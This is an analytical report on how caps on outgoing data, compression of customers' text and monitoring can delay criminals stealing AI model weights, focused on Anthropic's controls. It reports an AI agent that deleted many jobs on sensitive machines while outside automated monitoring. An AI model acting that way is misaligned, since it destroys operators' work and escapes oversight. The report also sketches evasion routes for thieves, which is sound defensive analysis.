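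Published counts for 2026 show fast growth, though less than that. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, about three times as many as ten months earlier. Its APIs, through which other companies' software uses the models, handled about 19 billion tokens a minute. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its APIs handled 6 billion tokens a minute. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that this figure had passed 15 billion by the end of March 2026.

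The table converts these counts to daily volumes, using the commenter's 10% share and two bytes per token.

| Service | Tokens per day, read and written | Text sent out per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7 TB |
| OpenAI's APIs, March 2026 | 21.6 trillion | 4.3 TB |
| Google's APIs, May 2026 | 27.4 trillion | 5.5 TB |
| All Google products, May 2026 | about 105 trillion | 21 TB |

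The output share is the least certain number here because neither company publishes it. A share of 5% would halve the volumes, and a share of 20% would double them. Storing each token as its number in the model's vocabulary takes two bytes, while ordinary text takes about four bytes per token. OpenAI's figures exclude ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users.

Even so, the counts support the objection. If OpenAI had a single cap just large enough for its API traffic in March 2026, a thief who used all of it could copy a 3 TB model in 17 hours. At the same rate, the APIs would produce Greenblatt's 8 billion books in about a year. He was roughly right about demand, but models have stayed much smaller than he assumed. Even at 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, more than three times the size of that model.

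Greenblatt warned that he was ignoring efficiency improvements, which would make the files smaller, and that developers might have to protect smaller models too. His argument also covers only text. A 1 MB image uses as much of the cap as half a million tokens, so a developer whose model produces many images or videos would need a far higher limit.

### Why a cap can still slow a thief at a busy service

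A developer can split its traffic among several data centres and cap each one separately. If OpenAI's APIs ran in ten data centres with equal traffic, each would send about 0.43 TB a day. An intruder who controlled one of them would need about a week to copy a 3 TB model, even if he displaced all the customer traffic there. Splitting the traffic helps only if he is confined to one data centre, because an intruder who controlled all ten could take a tenth of the model from each.

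The totals also include the output of every model the company offers. A developer could keep its most valuable model on separate machines, with a cap that covers only that model's answers. Greenblatt proposed several ways to reduce this traffic further. The model's intermediate reasoning and rejected draft answers can usually stay on those machines. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an adjoining facility with its own upload limit, so that most of their data never reaches the internet.

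A thief would also find it hard to use the whole cap. If every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, a scenario raised by a commenter on Rinberg's post, someone would almost certainly notice. To avoid an outage, the thief could invent fake customers or hide data in the answers to real ones. Greenblatt thought that large amounts of fake traffic would be hard to keep up for long, and that hiding much data in real answers would make them noticeably worse. If the thief could use only a tenth of the traffic from one data centre in the example, the theft would take ten weeks instead of one.

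Even a few days' delay can give the developer enough time to respond. At 10 Gbit/s, a 3 TB model can be copied out in 40 minutes, so an alarm after five minutes is of little use if the staff need an hour to react. A week's delay would have been longer than the three days Fireworks AI took to warn Uber. Rinberg's post treats the cap mainly as a way to gain this time, so the cap is of little use to a developer that has nobody watching for alarms.

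A slow theft also gives the developer a chance to spoil the partial copy. Greenblatt pointed out that the order of many components in a model is arbitrary, so a developer can shuffle them regularly without changing the model's answers. Pieces stolen before and after a shuffle don't fit together, and the thief would have to work out how they match or start again.

A cap on outgoing data would do little to delay the theft of small files. Using data from about 20 colleagues, Rinberg estimated that a team using a model on its own premises sends out around 0.7 GB a day. If the model is public and only its adapter is private, the adapter may be 10 to 200 MB. A cap that allowed the team's normal traffic would delay the adapter's theft by between 20 minutes and 7 hours.

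### Compressing customers' text

If customers' answers took up less space, the developer could set the cap lower. The method Greenblatt proposed needs a second, weaker model that the developer can afford to lose, with one copy inside the protected data centre and another outside. For each token of an answer, the weaker model estimates how likely every possible next token is. A technique called arithmetic coding then spends few bits on tokens the weaker model expected and more on those it did not. A token with probability *p* costs about

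−log₂ *p* bits

A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. The copy outside estimates the same probabilities and uses them to reconstruct the answer exactly.

In a small experiment for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger trained a small model to imitate a larger one and measured how well it predicted the larger one's answers. With those predictions, encoding the answers would take less than 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write more predictably.

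Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested the idea on a larger scale. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, which already limits outgoing data. The researchers sorted real conversations between people and chatbots into 50 topics and trained an adapter for each of ten topics on top of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They then compressed conversations that the adapters had not seen. Mistral-7B alone reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and adding the adapter for the right topic reduced it to 9%. When a program chose the adapter from the customer's question alone, the text was reduced to 10%. A second collection of conversations gave similar figures, 17% without adapters and 10% with the right one.

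The other two methods change the text. In one, the large model rewrites its own answer as briefly as it can before compression. On a set of competition maths problems, this reduced the answers to 3.4% to 3.9% of their original size.

The most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, a small Claude model, attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus, a much stronger Claude model, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the answers have to leave the data centre, at one bit each, because a copy of Haiku inside can generate the same questions as the copy outside. The ten bits are between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer from Opus.

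Rinberg's post converts these results into the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day. A 3 TB model would take three times as long.

| Treatment of customers' text | Days to steal a 1 TB model |
|---|---|
| No compression | 1 |
| Small model alone | 5 |
| Small model with an adapter for the topic | 10 |
| Short rewrite, then compression | 20 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 250, if the method always worked |

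The 250 days are hypothetical. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, the questions helped Haiku solve 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from a group of only 12 problems. Opus could also see the correct solution while it answered, which it could not do with a real customer's question.

Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the procedure with Haiku answering its own questions, so that no information came from Opus. On school maths problems, Haiku then corrected 19% of its failures, compared with 23% when Opus answered. On competition maths, it corrected 11% without Opus and 7% with it. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. The researchers did not test the method on open-ended requests such as creative writing or advice.

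Exact compression is much closer to practical use. Its main drawback is the extra computation, because the small model has to process every answer twice, once on each side of the cap. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. For a model like Kimi K3, which uses about 104 billion at a time, two passes through a seven-billion-parameter model would add about 13% to the computation needed to write the answer. Both copies of the small model also have to produce identical probabilities, which ordinary AI software does not guarantee. Tiny rounding differences between machines can garble everything after the first mismatch. A developer would have to fix that before using the method for paying customers.

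The 4.3 TB a day from OpenAI's APIs would shrink to 0.43 TB if compressed to 10% of its size. If outgoing data were capped at that amount, a thief who could use the whole cap would need a week to copy a 3 TB model. If the cap were split equally among ten data centres and the thief controlled only one, the copy would take ten weeks.

### Whether the delay outlasts criminals

The ransomware attackers in ExtraHop's survey had been inside for nearly two and a half weeks on average before anyone detected them. A delay of 3 days is well within that time, but delays of 30 and 150 days exceed it. To make a 3 TB theft last more than 17 days, a developer would have to keep the capacity available to a thief below about 175 GB a day. An intruder also needs time to find the weights and gain access to them, so he can't spend his whole stay copying.

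Suppose that an intruder faces the same risk of detection every day. An average stay of 17 days then implies a daily risk of about 1 in 17, and the probability of lasting *n* days is

(1 − 1/17)^*n*

The intruder's chance of surviving is then 83% for 3 days, 16% for 30 days and about 0.01% for 150 days. The last figure is far too low for a company with poor monitoring, where an intruder who has survived the first month may well survive the next four. FulcrumSec claimed to have spent more than two months inside Novo Nordisk, and the thieves in the Telus case claimed several months.

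The average stay may also understate how long criminals could remain undetected. Ransomware groups often reveal themselves by encrypting files or sending a demand once they have what they want. They can copy half a terabyte from an ordinary company in a day, so they have had little reason to practise staying for months. A group that wanted weights might be more patient, although each extra day would add to the risk of discovery and bring in no income.

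The thief may also need to send far less than the full file. Brown and colleagues found in January 2026 that an attacker can compress weights 16 to 100 times for theft, far more than is practical for normal use. This would cut the 30 days in the example to between 7 hours and 2 days, and the 150 days to between 1.5 and 9 days. A developer that wants the delay to outlast a typical intrusion should therefore plan for the theft of a much smaller file than the one it stores.

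Greenblatt's other main assumption is that the thief works over the network, as most of the criminals in this comparison do. The Silent Ransom Group, which uses flash drives, is an exception. Greenblatt's design includes searches and guards to stop this kind of theft, and a company that adopted only the cap would have no protection against it.

A cap does little against an extortionist who needs only one 17 GB file to prove the theft. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, sending that file would take about 4 hours, or about 20 hours if the extortionist used only the fifth of the cap that other traffic leaves unused.

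## Egress limits and monitoring that AI developers use

Among the large AI developers, Anthropic has published the most about limiting the data that leaves the systems where it keeps its model weights. But it has not disclosed how much data it lets out per day, so outsiders can judge its reasoning more easily than its results.

### Anthropic's controls in 2025

Anthropic introduced the limits in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of its two tiers of protection. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes six kinds of attack: attacks on employees' devices, attacks through software suppliers, physical break-ins, attacks on cloud systems, expansion of limited access rights, and finally exfiltration. Egress limits address only the last. They are one of more than 100 new controls and matter mainly once an intruder has passed the others.

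Anthropic expected the size of its weights to make a theft slow or conspicuous under its egress limits, and it had two other reasons for the limits. Setting them required staff to find out what data leaves internal systems and how, which helped them detect and respond to attacks. The limits are also a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection and which Anthropic thinks its weights may eventually need.

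Anthropic called the limits preliminary and experimental, whereas many of the other controls followed established practice. It expected the limits to become strict enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights unnoticed, which implies that they were not yet that strict in May 2025. They may also have been quite new. Anthropic's list of the ASL-3 security measures it was planning in October 2024 includes fake model weights as bait for intruders, but no egress limit (Anthropic, 2026).

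Anthropic highlighted three other controls alongside the limits. The first, two-party authorization, applies to any employee who needs access to the weights. The employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. To read the central store of weights, a thief with one engineer's password would also need the key and a made-up request that a colleague finds plausible.

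Software allowlisting lets only approved programs run on company devices. Anthropic says that allowlisting, together with software that monitors each device for signs of attack, blocks less sophisticated malware. Allowlisting would be less useful against a thief who copies files with an approved program, and ransomware groups often use ordinary file-copying software.

Change management covers the company's own code. Some changes now need extra reviews, programmers have to sign their changes cryptographically, and a named team is responsible for each critical part. Claude helps review routine changes. These rules can also protect the egress limits, because an intruder who could secretly edit the code that sets a limit could raise that limit before starting the transfer.

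Anthropic did not disclose the cap, whether it applies to each machine, each data centre or the whole company, or how quickly staff respond to an alarm. It also did not publish the results of any attempt to get a large file past the limits. The published description would fit a cap that delays a theft by a month or by only a few hours. Some secrecy is justified, because a thief who knew the alarm threshold could stay just below it. But an outside tester could confirm, for example, that a theft would take at least two weeks without revealing the exact number.

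### What Anthropic claimed in 2026

Anthropic's egress limits were still in place in 2026, although its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does not mention them. In the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but says the specifics may change. It had found fixed lists of required controls too rigid.

The policy still gives the limits some indirect protection. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what its risk reports describe, or to disclose noteworthy changes. Its February 2026 risk report lists egress limits first among ten notable security controls, so the company would have to disclose dropping them. But it might not consider a looser cap noteworthy, and outsiders couldn't detect the change because the original number is secret.

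Anthropic published its next risk report in August. Egress limits are still among the ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog rud.is. Anthropic revised the policy three times between February and August, and its summaries of the revisions do not mention egress limits.

In February, Anthropic said it had developed its security programme to protect ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminal groups. It did not give a success rate or an estimate of the likelihood of theft. That aim excludes three kinds of attacker: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop attacks using unknown software flaws, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

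Anthropic's protections are meant to stop most of the criminals in this comparison. Cl0p, the group behind the MOVEit thefts, is a borderline case because it exploits previously unknown flaws. But it buys its exploits, and the MOVEit thefts did not require the resources of a state, so it is probably among the attackers Anthropic aims to stop.

Excluding insiders leaves a larger gap. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic. That month, when it also activated ASL-3, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whom it defines by access rather than skill. A gang that hijacks an engineer's account still counts as an outside attacker, so the policy covers it. Anthropic does not claim to prevent the theft if the gang bribes the engineer to copy the weights, although two-party authorization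 and the egress limits might still stop it.

The August report, as rud.is summarizes it, gives three reasons protecting weights will get harder. First, Anthropic is adding computing capacity from several providers, whose security varies. Second, AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Third, stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its models in other ways, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly. The third reason matters most for criminals, who have so far got much of what they want from a stolen access key.

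### Which claims outsiders have checked

Outsiders have checked parts of Anthropic's security, but the company has not published an independent test of its egress limits. Anthropic holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, for which auditors examine general security practices. These certifications do not require egress limits designed to slow the theft of a multi-terabyte file. The company also hires outside specialists to simulate attacks, but the results are not public.

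External auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements that Anthropic called important. The audit seems to have been serious, but a design review can't show how well the finished system works. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Large companies usually have some exceptions, but even one can defeat an egress limit if it lets a machine that can read the weights send unlimited data.

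According to rud.is, Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of the August report and did not identify which six. It is unclear whether the egress limits are among them.

Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of its risk reports, but it requires a review only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. Reviewers see a nearly complete version and can publish criticism, but they are not allowed to reveal confidential details such as a model's size. Even after a thorough review, the public might therefore not know the size of the weights file or the egress cap, which are both needed to calculate how long the cap would delay a theft.

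### RAND's levels and where criminals fit

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights sorts attackers into five categories of increasing ability and defines a security level for each. The third category includes organized criminals and insiders. RAND describes an attack in this category as roughly what ten experienced professionals could do with several months and up to $1 million. Security Level 3 (SL3) should probably stop such attacks. SL4 and SL5 are for increasingly serious operations by states.

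Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names and purposes, but they are not equivalent. RAND includes insiders alongside criminal syndicates among the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, while ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most useful access. Anthropic lists RAND's report among the guidance it follows but does not claim to meet SL3. For models that could help develop new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole probably needs security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but this is a recommendation, and the company does not promise to reach that level on its own.

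RAND's most urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and making it harder to extract weights through the systems that use them. RAND lists physical bandwidth limits separately, among measures that developers would need against the most capable states and that would take years to develop. A developer that caps outgoing data to stop criminals is therefore using a simpler form of a defence that RAND discusses mainly for stronger opponents.

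If an attack lasts several months, say 90 days, a thief who can send about 33 GB a day could copy a 3 TB model. A developer relying only on delay would have to keep the egress available to the thief below that rate. Victims detect the average ransomware attacker much sooner than 90 days, so the cap could be looser if the developer can rely on detection.

Later guidance for SL5 calls for limits enforced by hardware, so that an intruder can't loosen them by taking over a server. Greenblatt's slow cables and independent byte counters would be limits of this kind. Anthropic describes its controls as "network-level restrictions", which could mean software or hardware. Ransomware groups routinely take over administrators' accounts, so the distinction matters for defending against criminals as well as states.

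### Other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less about outgoing data. In June 2024, OpenAI said that its research systems could send traffic only to approved internet addresses, that access to stored weights required approval from more than one person, and that it had additional monitoring to catch failures. An approved list restricts where data can go but not how much can leave. If the list includes a large cloud storage service, a thief might be able to send the weights to his own account there at full speed.

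The other three companies have mostly published goals. For models with particular dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security levels based on RAND's. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) promises restricted access and protection against exfiltration for its riskiest models. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its most important model information. None of the three documents gives a cap on outgoing data or a test result that would support a claim like xAI's.

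These developers' silence about egress limits is weak evidence about their actual security. A company may use strict limits and keep them secret, and Google has long experience in protecting large data centres. But customers and regulators can't credit a developer with an egress limit that it has never described.

### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic's weights are also in other companies' data centres. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February 2026, directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In late 2025, a critic argued on an online forum that such arrangements probably breached the company's own policy.

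Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force at the time, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, among others. The critic reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have such teams, and that a senior executive could give a team physical access to the machines that run Claude. A skilled team could then probably read the weights from a machine's memory. The critic cited a technical paper by Anthropic on securing such machines, and inferred that ordinary data centres did not yet meet the paper's recommendations.

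The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic objected that Anthropic had promised protection no matter how motivated the attacker was. The critic also suspected, with little confidence, that the new partnership with Microsoft had put the weights within reach of weaker attackers, but had no evidence about the machines that store the weights.

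A security executive at Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections applied to all of the company's cloud environments. Another employee said the scenario was out of scope because of the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders. The critic objected that hardly anyone would call a cloud provider's executives Anthropic insiders. The employee clarified that he meant only people with authorized access to the weights. He believed that everyone else at the partner companies was in scope and that the protections against them were strong, but said this was his impression and he did not know all the details.

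The two sides also disagreed about physical access. A defender of the cloud providers pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such protections. The outside review is better evidence than a company's own assurance, but it covered Amazon's design, not the protection of Anthropic's weights at all three providers.

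The critic was probably right that the policy's wording was unclear, since Anthropic's own employee could not explain why it defined an insider by access to systems and not to weights. Whether the company was in breach depends on contracts and technical controls that neither side could publish. The dispute has little bearing on extortion gangs, which lack a cloud executive's authority, but it shows a gap in the public information about egress limits. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security controls, but the nine examples it names, such as audit logs and protection against insiders, do not include egress limits. Partners may still have them, as the executive's reply implies, but no published document confirms it.

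### Copies outside the limit

An egress limit counts only the data that passes through a particular exit, so it does not protect copies of the weights that can leave another way. Developers need different controls for those copies.

| Location of the copy | How it could avoid the limit | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner's data centre | Leaves through the partner's own connections | Equivalent limits at the partner, encrypted memory |
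| Development machine | Uses a fast connection meant for research data | Separate networks, no weights on personal computers |
| Another account with the same cloud provider | Never crosses the developer's internet exit | Block on saving weights to unapproved storage |
| Portable drive | Uses no network | Searches, ban on storage media |

Several of Anthropic's ten controls can force a thief to use the capped exit. The company blocks staff and programs from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. It rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks, so a thief can't use stolen credentials directly from his own computer and would have to work from inside the company's network, where the limits can apply. Users with special privileges also have to log in again every hour, which makes it harder to sustain a theft lasting weeks with a single stolen session.

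The number of copies of a model's weights depends partly on commercial demand, because a popular product needs many machines to run it. According to rud.is, Anthropic restricts its Mythos 5 model to invited users because of its hacking ability, but the public model Fable 5 has identical weights and differs only in its safeguards. A thief could therefore steal the Mythos 5 weights from any machine that runs Fable 5, so restricting who can use Mythos 5 does not reduce the number of places from which its weights could be stolen.

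### Monitoring compared with capping

The amount of data a developer loses before it stops a theft is

data lost = transfer rate × (time until detection + time to respond)

Monitoring shortens the time a thief has to send data out, and a cap limits the rate. At 10 Gbit/s, a thief can take 4.5 TB during a one-hour delay, which is more than the size of most frontier models. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, the thief can take about 4 GB in the same hour, and only 200 GB if staff ignore an alarm for a weekend.

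In an April 2026 incident at Anthropic, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key for several models, including a preview of Mythos. rud.is reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that the preview had been within reach for about two weeks. The contractors did not get any weights. If a theft of weights went unnoticed for two weeks, a thief could send out about 150 TB at 1 Gbit/s, but only 1.4 TB under a cap of 100 GB a day.

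Monitoring can also have gaps. The August report describes an AI agent that deleted many jobs on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent was working outside Anthropic's automated monitoring, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. This monitoring covers the behaviour of AI agents, not network traffic, so the incident is not evidence of similar gaps in the egress alarms. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so staff would not notice an unmonitored theft of weights the way they noticed the deletion.

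A control can fail unnoticed if the setting that turns it off also turns off its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. An egress limit could fail in the same way if one program both enforced the limit and reported on it. A separate device that counts outgoing bytes would reveal the failure.

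Someone may raise an egress cap for a legitimate transfer, such as moving a model to a new data centre, and forget to lower it afterwards. A cap also doesn't separate stolen data from customer traffic, so a thief who stays under it can eventually take everything. Monitoring can reveal the raised limit or the steady extra traffic, and the cap gives staff more time to notice.

Anthropic's automatic blocking can cut the response time to seconds, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work, which may tempt staff to set the threshold high or add exceptions. Because model weights are so large, a threshold of several hundred gigabytes would rarely interrupt ordinary work and would still stop the theft of a multi-terabyte model partway through. This works only if the system adds up traffic over days or weeks, because a thief who sends 50 GB a day would never exceed a daily threshold of that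 size.
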